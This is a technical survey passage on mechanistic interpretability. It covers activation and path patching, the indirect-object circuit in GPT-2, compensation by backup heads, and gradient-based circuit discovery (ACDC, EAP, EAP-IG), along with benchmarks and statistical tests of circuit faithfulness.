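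Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts to compare noise with token replacement, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

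Restoring several layers together also produced a higher peak than the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. The peak was 1.40 times as high as that sum for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. When Zhang and Nanda restored single layers, the peak was weak.

Even the importance of the last subject token depended on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda used token replacement, its total effect was 4.33 times that of the tokens in the middle of the subject as measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as measured by the logit difference. The evidence for a narrow location in the middle layers is clearly weaker than the original tracing suggested. However, Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

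### Paths and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component, so it can't show which of them use the change. Suppose an early head and a later head that reads its output both affect the answer. The early head may act only through the later one, or it may affect the answer directly while the later one strengthens or weakens that effect. Patching whole components can give the same results in both cases.

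Path patching lets a change in one component's output (the sender) reach only one other component (the receiver). This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If the sender outputs s(x) on the clean input and s(x′) on the corrupted one, the experimenter adds s(x′) − s(x) to the stream that the receiver reads and leaves the stream unchanged for every other component. This tests one edge of the graph instead of one node. Pearl had already defined effects along selected paths by holding every other path at its reference value.

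Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching among other interventions to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" is repeated. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues report that several tests of the circuit, including its faithfulness, supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

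Patching whole heads finds only part of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", either by replacing the token or by adding noise, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the measure, each method found six of the thirteen heads in five of the classes, but not the same six. Token replacement found one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise found two S-inhibition heads and no name movers.

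When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method found all three name movers. So a head that one experiment misses may only be insensitive to the particular words changed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, since these help identify what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying everything it is supposed to handle, corrupting all the components outside it, and checking that the behaviour survives. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of prompts tested. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, find that a component's effect varies widely even between inputs of the same kind.

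Path patching also takes a lot of compute. Patching each of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's 84,715 edges separately on 1,000 questions would take about 85 million forward passes, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients.

### Compensation by other components

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little before took over their function. Wang and colleagues call these heads backup name movers, and researchers call the effect self-repair. The name movers and their backups form something like an OR arrangement, so ablation makes the name movers look less important than they are.

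The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which it made up for about 70% of the drop. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 2 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.6, which is often still enough to notice. Restoring components as well as corrupting them also helps, because restoring can detect each part of an OR arrangement separately.

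The amount of compensation depends on the behaviour. In a study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues compared the effect of changing all heads together with the sum of the effects of changing them one at a time. The two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 percent, so the heads' effects were largely independent.

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed a more systematic answer in *Slaying the Hydra*. They compare self-repair to a standard puzzle about causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference unless one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. The equivalent in a language model is to corrupt a component while pinning later components to their clean-run values, so that they can't compensate.

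Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the ranking of heads in the indirect-object circuit depended on how they measured the effects. When they corrupted the heads in the ordinary way, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When they averaged over many choices of which components to corrupt and which to pin, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backup heads.

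They also built a search method, JuntaLearner, which draws sets of heads, measures the damage from corrupting each set as a whole, and learns which heads belong in the most damaging sets. They tested it on fifteen model-task combinations, scoring how much of the behaviour disappeared when they corrupted a small circuit, with a maximum score of 1. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one fixed configuration per model, and ordinary patching of one head at a time averaged 0.64. JuntaLearner was much faster on the largest model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while ordinary patching took 97.

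The improvement in accuracy is therefore slight, and it did not come from pinning. Pinning all eligible components lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and raised only specificity on Qwen3-1.7B. This may be because every component outside the circuit is free to compensate in the final tests. Pinning helps establish what a head normally does, whereas ordinary ablation measures what the model loses without that head.

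The problem is probably worse for learnability, because the head has to stay disabled for a whole training run, and other heads may learn its function during that run.

### Activations outside the normal range

A model given an activation unlike any in its training may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the information the experimenter meant to remove. This is a particular problem with zero ablation and noise.

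Zhang and Nanda found evidence in the indirect-object circuit, which they call tentative, that noise disrupts how the heads work as well as removing information about the names. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, the name movers split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). One early head, which Wang and colleagues had found to help with the task, even appeared to harm it.

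Zhang and Nanda recommend using noise only where no suitable replacement tokens exist. Replacing tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even with a perfectly matched text, the patched run combines one head's output from one sentence with everything else from another, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. Checking attention patterns in the patched run, as Zhang and Nanda did, can show whether the heads still behave normally. Lee and colleagues also use noise to search for utility circuits, so their results call for the same caution.

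## Gradient estimates of patching effects, 2023 to 2025

Patching every edge of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,000 questions would take almost ten days at a hundred forward passes a second. Méloux and colleagues count two passes per edge and input, which would double that time. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. From 2023, researchers developed faster ways to search the graph, first by automating the search and then by replacing most of the patching runs with gradient estimates.

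### Automated search with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched repeatedly until only the important parts remained. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching:

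1. Start with the full graph and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the current node, replace the activation on one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the reduced graph. This is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
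5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

Once ACDC removes an edge, it leaves that edge corrupted while it tests the others. This matters when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. A search that only corrupts components one at a time misses both, but ACDC removes the first and keeps the second, because corrupting both would destroy the answer. Which one it keeps depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

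ACDC was tested on GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all in a circuit researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it kept nine heads, all from the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but none of that circuit's negative name movers. A lower threshold recovered those, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

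The replacement value also mattered. In two tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs. On a Python documentation completion task, zeros gave far worse results than corrupted inputs.

The nine-head search took 8 minutes on one GPU, using 50 sentences and a simplified graph. Some larger searches took several hours. But ACDC needs a new run for each edge it tests, so it scales badly to larger models.

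### One gradient for many edges

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of a patch without running it. It uses the same first-order approximation as TracIn, but for a change in activations instead of weights. Let L(e) be the output measure as a function of the activation e on one edge, with everything else as in the clean run. Its Taylor expansion around the clean value is

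L(e_corr) = L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∇L(e_clean) + higher-order terms

Leaving out the higher-order terms gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

L(e_corr) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∇L(e_clean)

If an edge carries (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 3) in the corrupted one, the difference is (−1, 2). With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to every edge in the graph and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). A node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so a small change on any incoming edge has the same effect as an equal change in the sum. All edges into a node therefore share one gradient. For an edge from sender u to receiver v,

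score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and ∇_v L is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. This requires two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass on the clean input. For 1,000 questions, that makes 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, however many edges there are. The rest of the work is one inner product per edge, which is cheap by comparison.

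Many recent models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. If every head had separate keys and values, this model's graph would have 183,555 edges instead of 84,715. Sharing makes the graph smaller but harder to interpret, because an edge into a shared key affects six heads, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients through all six. If a change would raise the margin by 2 through one head and lower it by 2 through another, the edge's score is zero even though both heads use it.

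Syed and colleagues tested how well the scores separate edges in hand-found circuits from all other edges. EAP did best on two of three tasks, and ACDC on the third. But EAP's scores estimated the effects of exact patching poorly. On the Python task, the R² between the two was only 0.27, and EAP's scores tended to be about twice the true effects. The worst errors involved edges from the input embeddings. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept improved the result, so Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to narrow the search and ACDC to finish it.

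### When the gradient misleads

A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. Suppose an activation a affects the output through min(a, 1), so the output rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the output falls from 1 to 0, a true effect of size 1. Multiplying the change in a by the gradient gives an estimate of 2 × 0 = 0 at the clean point and 2 × 1 = 2 at the corrupted point.

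Averaging the gradient at several points along the way from one point to the other gives a better estimate. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 evenly spaced points it is 0.96, and it approaches 1 as the number of points grows, because the integral of a function's slope over an interval is the function's total change. Researchers had used this technique, called integrated gradients, since 2017 to estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output.

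Plain EAP also fails completely when the output measure is KL divergence from the full model's output. This divergence is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero.

### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the two methods into edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For a clean input with embeddings x, a corrupted input with embeddings x′ and m steps, the procedure is:

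1. Run the model on x′ and save every node's output z′_u.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the blended input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) and run the model on it.
3. After each of these runs, compute the output measure, run a backward pass and save the gradient at every node's input. The last run, with k = m, uses the clean input itself and also supplies the clean outputs z_u.
4. Average the m gradients at each node's input.
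5. Score each edge u → v as the inner product of z′_u − z_u and the average gradient at v.
6. Repeat for every pair of inputs, average each edge's scores and select a circuit.

EAP-IG is the same as plain EAP when m, the number of steps, is 1. With m = 5, it takes six forward passes and five backward passes per pair. Hanna and colleagues found that using more than two steps gave similar circuits on the three tasks they checked, and chose five to leave a margin. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because gradients at blended inputs are usually not zero.

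They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks with GPT-2 small. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they ran the model with every edge outside the circuit corrupted. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's performance, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted model. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on every task. When the model had to name the country a capital belongs to, they were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb, the EAP circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges, largely because it lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

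Exact patching was clearly better than both gradient methods on the indirect-object task. Its circuits soon reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when measured by logit difference. On two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again beat EAP wherever they differed discernibly. Hanna and colleagues did not run exact patching on these models because it would have taken too much compute.

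These results weaken the earlier evidence for EAP, which was based on overlap with known circuits. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the nodes in the manually identified indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero. A circuit can include nearly all the right nodes and still have low faithfulness if it lacks an edge that other edges depend on.

It is less clear why EAP-IG works better than EAP. Its scores correlate more strongly with the effects of exact patching, and its top 50 edges overlap more with those of exact patching. But its errors are only slightly smaller and still large, and EAP's full ranking of edges is closer to that of exact patching. This is partly to be expected. In the example with min(a, 1), the average gradient converges to the true effect because the activation moves along a straight line while everything else stays fixed. EAP-IG instead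 blends the input embeddings, which changes all the activations together, so taking more steps doesn't make an edge's score converge to the effect of patching that edge alone.

One variant blends the sender's activations instead of the input embeddings. It must process the layers one at a time, so it needs more compute for deeper models, and Hanna and colleagues found its circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. A simpler method averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs. EAP-IG beat it only on subject-verb agreement. For min(a, 1), this two-point average happens to give exactly 1 because the bend is halfway between the two activations. For min(a, 1.5), the true effect is 1.5, but the two-point estimate is still 1 and the five-point estimate is 1.2.

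### Choices left to the user

EAP-IG produces a score for each edge, but which edges end up in the circuit also depends on several decisions by the experimenter.

The target function determines what counts as important. KL divergence measures any change in the output probabilities, while a logit difference measures only changes in the gap between the chosen answers. A logit difference can also favour circuits that prefer the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. On the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues found some small circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Lee and colleagues use a logit margin as their target, which could have the same problem.

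Researchers must also choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute scores. Ranking by signed scores selects the edges that most help performance, which gives a circuit that does better on the task but leaves out components that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores because these components also affect the model's behavior.

With absolute scores, it matters whether one averages across questions before or after taking absolute values. An edge that scores +2 on one question and −2 on another gets 0 if one averages first, and 2 if one takes absolute values first. Averaging first hides edges whose effect changes sign between questions. Taking absolute values first keeps them, but it also keeps edges whose scores are mostly noise, since random errors no longer cancel.

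Lee and colleagues take the absolute values of scores before combining them, which makes sense because they use Gaussian noise as corruption. If the noise is small, reversing its sign reverses the activation differences and therefore the sign of a plain EAP score. Signed scores would then largely cancel over many random draws, even for an important edge.

The last decision is how to turn scores into a graph. Syed and colleagues keep the K edges with the highest absolute scores, but this can leave nodes that receive nothing from the input or send nothing to the output. Hanna and colleagues remove such nodes and their edges. On subject-verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

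Hanna and colleagues therefore prefer a greedy search. It starts with a circuit containing only the final logits. Each step adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that sends it. Every node then has a path to the output, though not necessarily one from the input. The search can also miss a high-scoring edge if its receiver connects to the circuit only through low-scoring edges.

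### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on the same tasks and models. Its circuit tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and harder parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The scores below measure how far the behaviour of a method's circuits is from that of the full model, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column averages the scores across the eleven combinations of model and task.

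| Method | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder ARC, Llama-3.1 8B | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| EAP | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Information flow routes | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
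| Random edges | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |

Information flow routes measures similarity between a sender's output and a receiver's input, without any intervention. Its weak results suggest that causal estimates are worth the extra computation. Selecting whole nodes works badly, probably because including a node brings in all its outgoing edges, whether or not they matter.

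Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first overall, but that ranking includes a second measure, which rewards circuits for performing the task well. By the measure in the table, EAP-IG's lead over plain EAP is small and comes mainly from the indirect-object task. On the six combinations with multiple-choice questions, plain EAP averages 0.095 and EAP-IG 0.108. These questions are the closest in format to SciQ, so the benchmark gives little reason to expect EAP-IG to find better circuits than EAP on SciQ. The altered ARC questions change only the order or labels of the options, so the resulting circuits probably have more to do with how the model picks a letter than with its knowledge of science.

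Exact patching did worse than its estimates on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that exact patching tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of corrupting many edges together. A method that learns which edges to keep by training on many at once was competitive but needed too much memory for the larger models.

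The choice of corruption made more difference than the choice between EAP and EAP-IG. Plain EAP averaged 0.08 over the eleven combinations with activations from matched counterfactual texts, and 0.19 with mean activations. The comparison did not include Gaussian noise, and it somewhat favoured the matched texts because the final evaluation also used them.

### Later estimators

Some later work tries to make the scores more stable. Méloux and colleagues find that exact effects already vary between inputs, and that gradient estimates add to this variation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

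Relevance patching (2025) changes the gradient computation by treating some quantities inside the model's nonlinear parts as constants during the backward pass. For min(a, 1) at a = 2, such a rule might write the output as 0.5 × a and hold the 0.5 fixed. The gradient is then 0.5 instead of 0, and for a corrupted value of 0 the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. For a corrupted value of 1, the estimate would be 0.5, although the output doesn't change. Relevance patching can replace the ordinary gradient in EAP or EAP-IG, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests both versions on MIB.

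*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) takes another approach, a second-order correction. In general, a second-order estimate also accounts for how fast the gradient changes. If the output is a² and a changes from 3 (clean) to 1 (corrupted), the true change in the output is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at the clean point is 6, so the first-order estimate is −2 × 6 = −12. Adding the second-order term, ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, gives −8. But a second-order term computed only at the clean point wouldn't help with min(a, 1), because the function is flat there and both derivatives are zero.

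## Tests of whether a circuit is responsible, 2022 to 2026

EAP-IG scores every edge for any target an experimenter chooses, so it returns a circuit even if no particular part of the model produces that target. Researchers therefore need separate tests of whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour. They first compared the circuit with the full model, later with other circuits, and most recently have repeated the whole search to see whether it finds the same circuit.

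### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their indirect-object circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and F(C) is the same average with every head outside circuit C ablated.

A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)|, the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's score, is small. The full model scored 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. This is evidence that the circuit's heads are largely sufficient for the task, but it doesn't show whether the model also uses other heads.

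Suppose a model computes the answer in two separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that for every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small,

where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. In the example, taking C₁ as both the circuit and K leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has C₂ and answers correctly. The difference is large, so C₁ is incomplete.

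A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the differences were small. But a greedy search, which builds a subset by adding whichever head increases the difference most, found differences of up to 3.09, so the circuit is not complete by their own criterion.

The third criterion, minimality, rules out unnecessary heads. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some subset K such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the score noticeably. The subset is needed because of redundancy. In a circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a head from C₁ has no effect until C₂ is removed. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1 percent of the full model's score.

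The more faithful circuit is not always the better explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers differed from the full model by only 0.1, but the tests with random subsets and whole classes showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause an error. For example, they added "Mary had a good day" to a passage in which John gives something to Mary. Additions like this made the model rank the wrong name higher 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

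### Circuit performance ratio and circuit-model distance

A faithfulness score describes a circuit of one size, and a method could do well at that size and badly at others. Mueller and colleagues therefore combine scores from many sizes. They first define faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. If C_k is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a share k of the edges, the two combined measures are

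CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Higher is better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and zero is best for the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). Mueller and colleagues approximate both using circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1 and 100 percent of the model's edges.

A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at nearly every size has a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1. A second method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3, also at nearly every size, has a CPR of about 1.3 and a CMD of about 0.3. The second method scores better on CPR because its circuits do the task better than the model does, but the first scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model. A high CPR therefore suggests that a method finds components that help with the task, while a low CMD suggests that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.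 Neither metric measures whether the model needs the circuit or whether other tasks also depend on it.

Both measures have critics. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers a circuit's faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that growth from 1 to 2 percent of the model counts as much as growth from 50 to 51 percent, even though nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by then.

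When researchers know the true circuit, they can check a method's edges directly. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task, then measured how often each method ranked an edge inside the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG with blended activations did best, at 0.81. EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 0.71, as did information flow routes, a method that involves no intervention.

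### Hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an input should carry no information about the full model's score.
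- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a path added at random.

The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand and four that they had discovered in trained ones. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

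| Test | Built-in circuits | Induction | Docstring | Indirect objects | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for indirect objects and greater-than, failed every test. Their equivalence failures may not be serious, because a circuit fails that test even if it does only very slightly worse than the model on every input. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing a test is also limited evidence, since it means only that the test found no departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence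 and independence tests miss a real departure.

Two less strict tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90 percent of them. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large is likely to lack something important. The probability that it contains a given set of 68 edges is only 0.9⁶⁸, or less than one in a thousand.

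The other test, partial necessity, compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random circuits. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model. Corrupting either circuit in GPT-2 small by token replacement did more damage than corrupting the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that such damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

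### Why random edges are a weak control

Most edges matter little for any one task. When Méloux and colleagues searched for a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small under many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit. A random set of 100 edges contains on average 1.4 of those 464, and about one such set in 325 includes the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which can be essential.

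Almost any set of edges with high attribution scores will therefore beat a random set of the same size, including one whose edges only help the model read the instructions or produce a letter. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, even information flow routes beat random edges on eight of the eleven combinations of model and task. A search that beats random edges has found something important to the model, but it may not have found the mechanism under study.

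Some circuits fail even a comparison with random sets of components of the same size. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for components that determine which programming language a model writes in, and compared each circuit with 30 such sets. With a limit of 12 components, the circuit beat the random sets and pushed the model towards the intended language in only one of 15 combinations of model and language. With a limit of 40, it did so in six, including the one that succeeded with 12. Under each limit, the circuit had a significant effect in the wrong direction in two of the 15 combinations, so the test also has to check the direction of the effect.

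### Matched controls

A control is stronger if it resembles the circuit in everything except the property under study. Matching layers is a simple improvement, since removing a late head may have quite different effects from removing an early one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies "receiver heads", whose attention is unusually concentrated, and compares removing them with removing the same number of other heads from each layer. Matching became difficult for the largest set of 512 heads because some late layers had too few other heads left.

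Matching control heads on the wrong property can exaggerate a head's effect. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one attention head from Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads whose output weights had a similar norm. Most of the head's apparent importance may therefore have come from the size of its output weights.

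Controls are harder to match on attribution score, because a circuit made of the highest-scoring edges leaves no edges outside it with equally high scores. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) addresses this by grouping nodes by type, layer and score range, then drawing equal numbers from inside and outside the set being tested. The set was more specific to the task than its matched control for some tasks but not others.

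A circuit for another task is a useful control because its edges also score highly, but for a different target. If removing it damages learnability as much as removing the supposed learnability circuit does, the damage is probably not very specific to learnability.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses two other controls. The first runs the same search procedure with the edges in random order, which gives circuits with a median size 50 times that of the originals. The second replaces each head that feeds directly into the logits with a different head from the same layer. This lowers accuracy, while adding a random edge leaves it unchanged, so the result depends on which heads the circuit contains.

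The outcome measure can hide differences between a circuit and its control. On questions with four options, accuracy rarely falls far below 25 percent. If removing the circuit and removing the control each bring accuracy down to that level, the two look equally important even if their effects differ in other ways. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns of such floor effects and of code that ablates the wrong quantity. It also finds that an effect can replicate on new controls while its specificity to the task does not.

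### Damage to other tasks and double dissociation

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure specificity by subtracting the damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. The damage to a task, which they call "kill", is 0 if removing the circuit has no effect and 1 if it is as harmful as corrupting every component in the search. They define

net = min(1, kill on target) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

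If removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on four others, the average damage to the others is 0.3 and the net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A circuit whose removal damages every task equally gets a net score near zero. The limits in the formula keep extra damage to the target, or an improvement on another task, from offsetting collateral damage.

Removing a circuit may seem to affect one signal specifically only because that signal is easier to disturb. Suppose removing circuit A lowers one signal by 40 percent and another by 5 percent. Removing any important components might do the same. The first signal's fragility becomes a much less plausible explanation if removing circuit B lowers the second signal by 40 percent and the first by only 5 percent.

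Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of patients who can speak but not sing and others, with lesions elsewhere, who can sing but not speak. Learnability and challenge are a poor pair for this test because both scores depend on the model's margins.

Overlap between two circuits is a less direct test. Two random sets of a and b heads from a model with N heads share ab/N heads on average. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) removes attention heads until models give answers like those of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders. Over 13 pairs, the Broca's and Wernicke's sets shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. This suggests that the two mechanisms are entangled, although overlapping sets can still have different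 effects.

Measuring edge overlap and testing function can also lead to different conclusions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for the rules of language with circuits for its use. The two groups were not separate when measured by shared edges, but circuits tested on tasks other than their own did better on those from the same group. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses EAP-IG and reports a clearer separation. The arithmetic circuits were similar for numerals and number words, and did not interact causally with circuits for parsing sentences of comparable complexity.

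### Different methods and several right answers

A faithfulness score such as 87 percent depends on both the circuit and how the rest of the model is ablated. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the procedure. Its score changed when they ablated edges instead of nodes. When they ablated nodes, the score was lower with activations from individual sentences than with mean activations, and with mean activations it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific token positions, had a median faithfulness well over 100 percent.

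More fundamentally, there may be no single right circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and three co-authors, examines a setting small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the model's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several incompatible algorithms matched the network's computation perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

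In general, passing a test does not rule out other circuits that would also pass it. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and more data doesn't remove it. In the example with two parallel sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂ are both perfectly faithful on every input, although they may have no edges in common. In this case, completeness can show that each is only part of the mechanism.

### Variation across samples and noise levels

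Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change in practice. They first used exact patching on GPT-2 small to separate real variation between inputs from errors in the gradient estimates made by edge attribution patching (EAP). The coefficient of variation for an edge's effect (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often around 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with EAP.

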